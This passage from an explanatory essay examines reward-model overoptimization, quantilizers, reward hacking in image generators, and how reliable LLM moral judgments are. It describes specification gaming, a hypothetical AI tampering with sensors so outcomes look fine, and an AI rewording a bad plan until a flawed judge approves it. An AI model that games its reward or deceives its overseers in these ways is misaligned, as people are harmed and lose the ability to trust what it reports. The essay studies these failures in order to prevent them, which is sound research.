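Karwowski and colleagues also found a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward starts to fall. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how far apart they are. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. Because the rule has to be safe for every possible true reward within the limit, it often stops optimization while the actual one is still rising.

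The distribution of errors matters as well as their size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat a proxy as true utility plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed (roughly, extreme errors are not very rare), a language model can achieve an enormous average score by giving a few answers that the proxy vastly overrates. It can do this with no gain in true utility while staying very close to its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting point can raise true utility without limit.

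The scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the models' errors were too. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably depend on true utility. The spike is an extreme example of this dependence because it puts the largest error on the worst state.

### When a low average error is enough

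Developers usually know something about a reward model's average error but very little about its largest error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how the average error limits the loss from optimization. They define ε as the square root of the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, taken over the answers the language model would ordinarily write to a prompt. If the score is off by 1 for one answer in a million and exactly right for the rest, ε is 0.001.

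Huang and colleagues' limit on the loss from best-of-*n* sampling has two parts. One shrinks as *n* grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows in proportion to ε√*n*, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated answer. With ε = 0.001, and leaving out constant factors, the growing part is 0.01 for *n* = 100, 0.1 for *n* = 10,000 and 1 for *n* = 1,000,000. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the limit at *n* = 1,000,000 allows the entire reward to be lost. They also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

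The guarantee improves as the error shrinks. For a fixed *n*, cutting the error to a tenth also cuts the growing part to a tenth. If the developers choose the best *n* for each error level, the limit on the total loss falls roughly in proportion to ε^(2/3), so making the error a thousand times smaller makes the limit about a hundred times smaller.

This is consistent with the spike theorem. For any error rate above zero, some proxy is ruinous under unlimited optimization, but if the amount of best-of-*n* sampling is fixed, a low enough error rate keeps the harm from overrated answers small. Developers can therefore work out how accurate a reward model needs to be if they know how hard they will optimize it. They can't rely on any fixed level of accuracy if they expect the optimization to keep growing.

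They can also limit the optimizer, as Cross and colleagues recommend, mentioning quantilizers. Huang and colleagues propose a sampling method that caps how many times more likely any answer can become. If good answers make up 1% of what the language model ordinarily writes, and ε is again 0.001, their formula gives a cap of about 10,000. A disastrous answer that started with a probability of one in a million could then reach at most about 1%, however many answers the method draws. In a test on grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-*n* rose and then fell as *n* increased, while the capped method's accuracy did not fall.

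Choosing the cap well requires a good estimate of ε. The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. A reward model with a very low average error over its test prompts can still have a large error on a few of them, and the guarantee is much weaker for those prompts.

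## Generated human faces: sampling from a learned concept and maximizing it

Whether training tends to produce ruinous scores depends partly on what kinds of mistakes learning makes. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, returns to her earlier comparison with a face that has no nose and considers what image models have learned. A human face is complicated, and nobody can list everything that makes an image look like one. By the reasoning of the 2009 essay, faces are fragile too. Yet the website This Person Does Not Exist, which displays computer-generated portraits, almost never shows one with a blatant error. Grace printed eight without picking the best. She reports once seeing a face made of neon green goo, but thinks developers could make such errors very rare if they wanted to.

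A person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. A network that learns from photographs of faces is unlikely to omit the nose, because nearly every photograph has one. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion that value is fragile after the methods had changed. She expects learned values to get closer to human ones with more data. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as AI has learned faces might well carry them out better than she does.

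This is a good answer to the argument that learning must drop some human values because they are complex. It is less reassuring about attributes that rarely appear in the training examples, because a generator that never drew an eye patch would still seem almost perfect to most viewers.

### The most facelike image

Two researchers replied to Grace that a face generator only has to produce typical faces. An AI that outperforms people has no examples of such performance to copy, so the obvious way to get it is to search for whatever a learned model scores highest. They said that if someone did this with a network that recognizes faces, the highest-scoring image would not be a face.

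Let *x* be an image. A generator is a probability distribution *p*(*x*) from which we draw images at random. A scorer is a function *f*(*x*), which we maximize by finding the image with the highest score. An error in the generator matters only as often as the faulty image is drawn. If *p* gives green goo a probability of one in a million, it will appear about once in a million draws. An error in the scorer matters if it gives a bad image the highest score. Suppose *f* gives every good face at most 0.9 and gives some pattern of static the highest score, 0.95. The maximizer then outputs that static every time, even if *f* is right about every image anyone has ever looked at.

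There is a lot of room for such errors. About 10^1,900,000 different color images of 512 by 512 pixels are possible, and nearly all look like static. The scorer's training examples come from the tiny remainder, so it must extrapolate to score any other image.

Even the generator's own probability can be a bad thing to maximize. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, but its chance is less than one in 10^22. Sequences with about 60 heads are each less probable, but there are so many of them that nearly every set of 100 flips produces one.

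The portrait website relies on both kinds of network. A generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as photographs, while the discriminator keeps learning to distinguish generated images from photographs. If the generator produces a strange image that the discriminator wrongly accepts, further training teaches the discriminator to reject it. A commenter predicted that if developers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the faces would turn weird and inhuman. A reward model that stays fixed while a language model trains against it is like the frozen discriminator.

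Grace's defenders answered that nobody makes faces by maximizing facelikeness, and that future AI might likewise plan by sampling plans of the kind that turn out well. Her critics thought this would keep an AI too close to what people have already done. One predicted that a generator whose training images included no faces would produce nightmarish ones if someone steered it toward faces with a scorer. Nobody in the exchange ran that experiment, but it illustrates their disagreement about how far a useful AI has to go beyond its examples and how accurate its scorer is when it does.

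Faces are also unusually easy to judge. People can tell at a glance whether a portrait looks right, and a bad one does no harm. Grace's two critics were more worried about an AI that tampers with the sensors people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward model that predicted human judgments perfectly would still give that outcome a high score. More data of the same type would not fix this, because the error is already in the judgments.

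### Tuning image generators against learned scores

Around 2015, researchers who searched for images that maximized a classifier's confidence found patterns that meant nothing to people. More recent experiments are a better test of Grace's argument because they start with a capable generator, use scores learned from large numbers of human choices, and train the generator much as developers train chatbots.

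Tan, Liu and colleagues (*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, 2026) trained the image generator FLUX.dev to make images with a higher PickScore, a score from a network trained on people's choices between pairs of images. For each of 37,523 prompts, the generator made a group of images, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers then generated 100 images for each of 85 other prompts and used features from two image-recognition networks, DINO and CLIP, to measure how much the images differed. The last column of the table estimates how many really different images each set of 100 contains.

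| Training | PickScore | Diversity (DINO) | Diversity (CLIP) | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 5.1 |
| PickScore alone | 0.243 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| PickScore with a Kullback–Leibler penalty | 0.233 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 3.6 |
| PickScore with a diversity bonus | 0.238 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 4.8 |

Training on PickScore alone also raised all five of the other quality scores the researchers checked, so the individual images probably got better, but variety fell sharply. PickScore rates one image at a time, so a hundred copies of an excellent portrait get the same average score as a hundred different portraits of equal quality. The objective therefore leaves out variety across a set, however many human choices the network learned from. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, and variety is missing because the score is computed on single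 images, not because people forgot to list it.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting point recovered less than half of the lost diversity and gave up more than half of the gain in PickScore. A bonus for images that differ in DINO's features restored diversity to its original level and kept about 70% of the gain. The bonus directly rewards what the DINO column measures, so the CLIP column is the fairer test, and diversity recovered there too. But this remedy adds diversity to the objective by hand, so it depends on someone noticing that diversity was lost.

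Other flaws are visible in a single image. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on several scores, including HPS, which also learned from human preferences. Training on HPS made the colors garish. Each score they tried led to images with distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or merged bodies, such as a person with a bear's head.

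To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with such a defect. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and a widely used aesthetic score did so in only 84. ImageReward, the best of the existing scores, did so in 133. So for defects like these, two popular scores came close to leaving out an attribute that almost anyone would mention, even though the defects were plainly visible.

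Omitting it did not make the tuned generator worse than the original overall. On a separate benchmark, training on HPS raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45 and aesthetic quality from 0.38 to 0.61. Part of the harm was that the generator improved less than it could have. Hong and colleagues added a second score by asking a general vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic defects, using instructions they had refined on about 200 examples. With both scores, realism rose to 0.58, while aesthetic quality slipped to 0.55. Combining HPS with an object detector helped much less, because neither was sensitive to the defects. Longer training can do more damage, and the measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps on HPS alone.

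*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to satisfy a rule instead of a learned score. The rule, GenEval, automatically checks that an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while HPSv3, a newer score learned from human preferences, fell from 9.70 to 6.73, and diversity fell from 21.84 to 15.6. The images became noisy and their backgrounds blurred, and GenEval checks for neither.

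Training on object checks thus lowered a learned measure of quality, whereas training on PickScore had raised several. This fits Grace's claim that a learned objective leaves out less than a written one, but the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different generators and different amounts of training. The learned scores may also miss some of the same defects, so they could all rise even if the images had those defects.

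In He and colleagues' experiment, penalizing every departure from the original generator preserved quality, with HPSv3 at 10.17, but GenEval reached only 0.81. Their method raised GenEval to 0.95 and kept HPSv3 at 9.27, slightly below where it started. It compares each image's rank under GenEval with its rank under two learned scores and penalizes only the most suspicious 10% or so. It also gives extra credit to good images that differ from their neighbors, which raised diversity to 24.95. The method depends on how well the two learned scores distinguish bad images from good ones, and one of them is the aesthetic score that did worse than chance on Hong and colleagues' pairs.

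Developers can also stop training early. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that this avoids the collapse without removing its cause, and *PAST* (2026) still calls the problem unresolved. Without such limits, training can make even the subject of the picture unrecognizable, which *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls semantic collapse. Grace is therefore right about what a generator produces when people sample from it, and her critics are right that a fixed learned score can stop tracking quality when training optimizes it strongly enough. Moderate training made the images somewhat less varied, which is a real loss, but improved them by most measures.

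### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, the mild optimizer that Turner contrasted with a maximizer. It starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, and picks at random from the fraction *q* that scores best on the proxy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI tasked with reducing cancer. A maximizer with a careless objective might give people some other fatal disease first. A human would hardly ever do this, so a quantilizer that samples from human actions is unlikely to do it either.

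The guarantee takes two steps to prove. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q* under *D*, so it divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to one. All other actions get zero. (If the cutoff falls on a single action, the quantilizer keeps just enough of its probability to reach *q*.) Hence *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the proxy overlooks, which is never negative. Then

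expected harm = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The last sum is the expected harm of acting as the trusted distribution does, so quantilizing multiplies expected harm by at most 1/*q*.

With *q* = 0.01, the factor is 100. Suppose one in a million actions from the trusted distribution leads to a disaster that the proxy doesn't account for. In the worst case, all of these actions score in the top 1%, and the quantilizer picks one of them with a probability of one in 10,000. A maximizer would be certain to cause the disaster if one of them had the top score. But the quantilizer's guarantee depends on how good the trusted distribution is. If 1% of a generator's portraits had a third eye and the scorer gave those portraits the highest scores, every portrait from a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could have a third eye.

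Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit, because any given image gets only 100 chances to appear. The quantilizer's picks score slightly higher on the proxy, averaging the 99.5th percentile compared with about the 99th for best-of-100. According to MIRI, no strategy with the same limit on harm can score higher on the proxy than the quantilizer. But the limit also applies to good actions. A brilliant idea that people would have once in a billion tries becomes at most 100 times more likely, so a quantilizer lacks much of what makes a powerful optimizer attractive.

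Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee fails if the proxy can overlook unlimited benefits as well as harms. Suppose 1% of human actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and another 1% have a hidden harm of 100. These effects cancel on average, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. But a quantilizer could select exactly the second group and cause a harm of 100 every time.

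Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them on recordings of human play and giving them faulty proxies. In one task a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy measured how far it leaned. A standard reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers got higher true scores than the standard agents in all three tasks. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee.

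It is also unclear where a trusted distribution for an advanced AI would come from. If a model of a person were accurate enough to predict the next action with near certainty, a quantilizer would have almost nothing to choose from. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The limit also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. If each of ten choices can make an action 100 times more likely, a particular sequence of ten can become up to 10^20 times more likely. A quantilizer that picks a whole plan at once keeps the factor of 100, but it needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

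## GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes: what knowing human values settles

Grace used faces to argue that a network can learn a concept nobody knows how to write down. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about human values. Anyone could describe a situation to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model released that March, and ask whether the situation was good or bad. The answer was usually close to what a sensible person would say. Barnett concluded that a usable statement of human values was easier to get than MIRI's earlier writing had implied.

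He had in mind examples like the one in Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its center, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wisher also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, but didn't think to mention it. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, told a similar story in a 2017 talk. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about, which makes it a subset proxy. GPT-4 rarely makes this kind of mistake, because it generally does what people mean by an instruction.

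Barnett expected that people could soon ask such models to score almost any outcome and use the scores as a value function about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. He thought it unreasonable to ask for more. The genie fails because it lacks judgments any wisher would make, not because it lacks an ideal morality.

### Understanding, scoring and caring

Barnett separated three problems that people often discuss as one. The first is building a system that understands human values well enough to predict what people approve of, though such a system might still lie about them or stay silent. The second is getting an explicit function that scores outcomes, which is more useful because people can check its answers and connect it to other software. The third is building a system that cares about those values, in the sense that it acts on them. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected an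 advanced AI to have trouble understanding people, and he didn't think anyone had solved the problem of caring. He claimed only that MIRI had also expected the scoring function to be hard to get, and that GPT-4 came close to being such a function.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would give a thumbs-up. He compared GPT-4's success to progress on smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need them, but friction in the bearings is not why nobody has built one. In a preface he later added to the essay about wishes, he says the complexity of values matters because developers would have to get a large amount of information into an AI's preferences, which he considers much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions.

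Barnett answered that he had never attributed the other view to MIRI. He accepted another participant's summary as reasonably accurate. According to that summary, complexity was supposed to make human values a small target that nobody would hit by chance, but now that GPT-4 exists, a program can refer to human values with one short line of code that asks GPT-4 what is good. A critic objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody would call it progress on alignment. A defender of Barnett replied that the person who answered would know too little about the decision and think too slowly to advise on every step, while a language model built into the system could use all the information the system has.

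Another objection is harder to answer. As a model learns more about the world, it needs less extra information to specify anything in it, including goals that nobody wants. Suppose that human values used to take 1,000 bits to specify and the goal of getting human approval took 990, and that a better model reduces these to 30 and 20. If every extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, approval is about a thousand (2^10) times as likely as human values both before and after the improvement, even though both goals have become much easier to specify. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. This objection also concerns what an AI would come to care about, so it doesn't affect Barnett's claim about the scoring function.

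Other participants doubted that predicting human preferences could be separated so sharply from caring about them. One said that people don't understand language models' internals well enough to be confident that the models merely predict human preferences, and that training does change how they act. Another thought current models do care in some sense, and that the main question is whether they would still do so in new situations and under much stronger optimization. That commenter described a testable result that would make them more hopeful, which is a model that nobody can trick into ignoring its guardrails, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

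### Everyday dilemmas and extreme futures

Soares objected more directly to the scoring function. He said the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that are still worth pursuing when a very powerful system optimizes for them. GPT-4 can work out what to do when Alice is in labor and the car has a flat tire, but he said everyday dilemmas like this don't test for such concepts. He didn't think people could name these concepts directly either, though sufficiently careful people might manage it indirectly, by pointing the AI at a process for working out what they want. He expected a worse outcome if the AI relied on a language model's picture of how people reflect, because small flaws in that picture could lead to very different conclusions.

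This is the strongest reply to Barnett, and the spike in Cross and colleagues' proof illustrates it. Barnett asked his critics to name something that people can do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that the next models, if trained only on text from before about 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not suggest that the machines work out what people would want on reflection. He admitted that this tested the ability in question only tangentially. It seems to measure originality more than moral judgment.

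Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". The term can mean what people say they value, or how they judge particular situations when asked. It can also mean what people would endorse after long reflection with better information and new arguments, which MIRI calls coherent extrapolated volition. One commenter pointed out that a model can supply the first kind by answering questions, but would need to invent new moral concepts to supply the second, which he considered far beyond GPT-4. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain, and would have to argue their way through them.

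Barnett replied that an AI with a limited task doesn't need the values people would reach on reflection. MIRI itself had recommended starting with such systems, and had said that even a task like curing cancer without harming patients would be difficult to specify. Barnett considered GPT-4 substantial progress on that smaller problem. His reply seems right about limited tasks, since a doctor can treat cancer without a theory of the ideal future. It is a weaker answer to the 2009 essay about fragility, which concerns a mind that controls everything.

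Another commenter went further than Barnett and argued that books and the web already determine human values in great detail. In that case, developers' main obstacle is locating those values in the text without picking out something that only resembles them, rather than the values' complexity or the need for precision. Human writing contains far more about grief, boredom and broken promises than any programmer would list, but it can settle many cases that people have discussed without settling how to extend those judgments to strange new ones. The same commenter doubted that any finite body of data could be enough, because the world keeps producing new questions, and thought AI would have to remain open to correction.

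### How closely models match people

Barnett's claim about ordinary judgment is easier to test than claims about reflection. In an early attempt, researchers trained a model called Delphi on 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated American crowd workers, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Later, general-purpose models did well without such training. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings (the maximum is 1). In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated a language model's explanations of moral judgments as better than human-written ones, although they could usually tell which were which.

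Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that such scenarios were too similar to text in the models' training data. They took 30 of the 464 and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both. The table gives average ratings before and after the change for people and for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

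| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing an elevator door before an elderly neighbor → mosquito gets in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

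The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average after the rewording, whereas GPT-4o-mini changed its ratings by only 0.42 and Llama 3.1, the larger model that did best, by 1.18. The models apparently responded more to the familiar wording than to the changed meaning.

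Schröder and colleagues tested older and mostly weaker models on sentences chosen to mislead them, so their results don't show how often today's best models go wrong. People weren't perfectly careful readers either, and gave an average rating of +1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. But the experiment shows why near-perfect agreement on familiar cases can be very weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones. A model that had learned only which phrases usually go with approval could pass the original test.

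More recent models do well on harder material. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) selected 500 short moral problems from an existing benchmark, leaving out those a reader could answer from the wording alone. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority 88% to 89% of the time, and any two annotators agreed 88% of the time. With three annotators and two possible answers, each annotator therefore sided with the majority about 94% of the time, but that majority included the annotator's own vote. The models were thus close to the level of one more annotator, as Barnett had claimed. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so people from elsewhere might agree with the models less.

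Models also tend to be more extreme than people. The Moral Machine, a large online survey, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes follow-up work in which larger models preferred the same options as most people but chose them nearly every time, while people's choices were more mixed. Exaggerated scores can still rank outcomes correctly, so a system that picks the highest-scoring outcome would make the same choice as it would with accurate scores. Exaggeration matters when the system must weigh a small gain for one person against a large loss for another, or a safe option against a gamble.

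### The same conflict told differently

A judge of outcomes should give the same verdict when only the wording changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests whether models do this, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither. A fifth model then rewrote each post in several ways. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

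Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than the roughly 8% that changed when the models judged the same text again. Telling the story from a different point of view, for instance in the third person, altered 24.3%. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, those three blamed him.

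How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered too. Asking the model to explain itself before its verdict instead of after changed 22.8% of the verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models only the story, with no instruction to assign blame, the models mostly offered support and practical advice. In that test, 55% of the verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the sample had equal numbers of each type of verdict, while more than half of the full set blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. Another model also had to turn the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same job agreed only 66% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts, so they were not clearly steadier.

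Nobody asked people to judge the same rewrites, so people might waver too. The verdicts were least stable where the conflict was ambiguous. Rewriting changed about half of the verdicts that blamed both sides or neither, but only 9% of those that blamed the other party. The prompt's language can also change a model's judgment, which is harder to excuse as a response to ambiguity.

A verdict should sometimes change when the facts do. Many people who wouldn't smuggle medicine for a stranger would do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, along with versions that spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. A survey of 132 people on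 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. Family ties shifted people's answers the most, by 12 points, and a statement of the benefits shifted them the least, by 8, though it had the largest effect on most models.

Agreement with people on the basic dilemmas also did not predict whether a model's judgments would shift in the same cases as theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the basic dilemmas, but its shifts in response to family ties had a correlation of only 0.09 with theirs. An older and much smaller model agreed on only 35% of the basic dilemmas, but its shifts in response to emotional descriptions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so the ranking of particular models means little. The result still matters for Barnett's proposal because a scoring function has to compare outcomes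 that differ in these ways.

### Training on a written statement of values

AI companies no longer convey what they want from a model only through people's choices between answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the values and behavior it intends for its Claude models. Anthropic writes that it generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. By good values it means real care and the practical wisdom to apply it, not a fixed list of correct values. It expects Claude to reason with human concepts because Claude learned from human text.

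According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the principles in its constitution during training to criticize and revise its own answers. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses the document to create training text and rank answers. This is close to what Barnett had in mind, since a fairly short text can convey a great deal to a model that already knows what honesty and cruelty are. The document is over 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, a tiny fraction of the text a language model learns from.

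The document is also an attempt to solve the problem of caring, though Askell and colleagues don't claim that it succeeds. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that, before the official release, a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a text describing its values. Anthropic confirmed that the text had been part of the model's training. This shows that the model had learned the text, but not how reliably it acts on it. Askell and colleagues say that training is far from perfect and that a given version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, so for now they put support for human oversight ahead of the model's broader ethical judgment. They also worry about how narrow rules generalize. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks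 to.

### Missing values and misapplied ones

Machidon and colleagues asked annotators and models to give reasons for their verdicts, to find differences that the verdicts alone don't reveal. One problem is about whether someone should pay cash at a toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators said it was irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong, apparently because of the theft. In problems about duties and excuses, promise-keeping was the annotators' most common moral reason, at 27% of those they gave. The models cited it much less often and emphasized harm, respect and justice more.

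The models sometimes cited promises, so this looks more like a value given the wrong weight than a missing one. The annotators also differed a lot from one another. On a scale from 0 (no shared reasons) to 1 (identical reasons), the overlap on these problems averaged 0.27 between two annotators and 0.24 between an annotator and a model. The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

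*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) offers a better candidate for an omission. The study compared how five models and two groups of people judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. People and models generally judged the doctor more favorably for reporting it. But on a six-point scale, people rated the doctor who reported the fraud as no more eager to help others, and suspected the doctor of more hostility toward a colleague, by 0.66 points. Every model rated the doctor who reported the fraud as more eager to help, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and no model's hostility rating rose as much as people's did.

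People who suspected hostility also judged the doctor's character less favorably. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models, and close to zero in some. That is roughly the pattern we would expect in this one story if an attribute were missing. But the models gave many ratings near the top of the scale, which makes such links harder to find. A model that fails to detect malice in a whistleblower may also well detect it in a bully.

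*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with a representative sample of American adults, using a theory that sorts moral concerns into groups such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Most models gave more weight than the sample did to the concerns that liberals emphasize and less to those that conservatives emphasize, and more capable models differed more from the sample. This may be partly because of whose judgments developers collect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can identify these groups of concerns from a model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, but that models still make concrete judgments that conflict with the abstract principles they endorse.

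The evidence suggests that GPT-4 has learned familiar human values but weighs them differently from people and applies them inconsistently. It can't rule out that other values are missing, because researchers can test only for values they think to include, in situations they can describe. Inconsistency can do harm even if no value is missing. Suppose an AI can submit a bad plan to such a judge in ten different wordings, each with a 10% chance of approval. If the chances are independent, at least one wording succeeds 65% of the time. Real chances would be less independent, because wording affects the verdict much more in some cases than in others, and a plainly terrible plan might be rejected in every wording. An AI that searched for the best wording would gain most on plans where people also find it hard to say what is right.

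## Reward models under increasing optimization

Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores optimizes against a learned judge much harder than resubmitting a bad plan in ten wordings does. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the quality of answers changes as this optimization gets stronger. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's choices between the answers in 100,000 pairs. They then optimized a language model's answers for a small model's score and tracked the gold score. The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

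### Measuring how far a model has moved

To plot gold score against optimization strength, Gao and colleagues needed a number for the strength. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the original model writes answer *x*, and *P*(*x*) the probability after optimization. Then

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

KL divergence is zero if no probability has changed, and it is measured in nats. A quantilizer that keeps the best 1% of answers makes each of them 100 times more likely, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

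For best-of-*n* sampling there is an exact formula. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, so that *u* = 0 is the worst and *u* = 1 the best. The other *n* − 1 samples all rank below an answer at *u* with probability *u*^(*n*−1), so best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of that answer by *n* · *u*^(*n*−1). The average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

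With *n* = 100, this gives 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. The largest experiment used *n* = 60,000 and reached about 10 nats.

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and counting gains in standard deviations of the gold score, they are

best-of-*n*: gain = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*)

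reinforcement learning: gain = *d*(*a* − *b* · ln *d*)

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, *a* describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and *b* describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and the curve correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

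The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. The table uses the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Samples (*n*) | KL in nats | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
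| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

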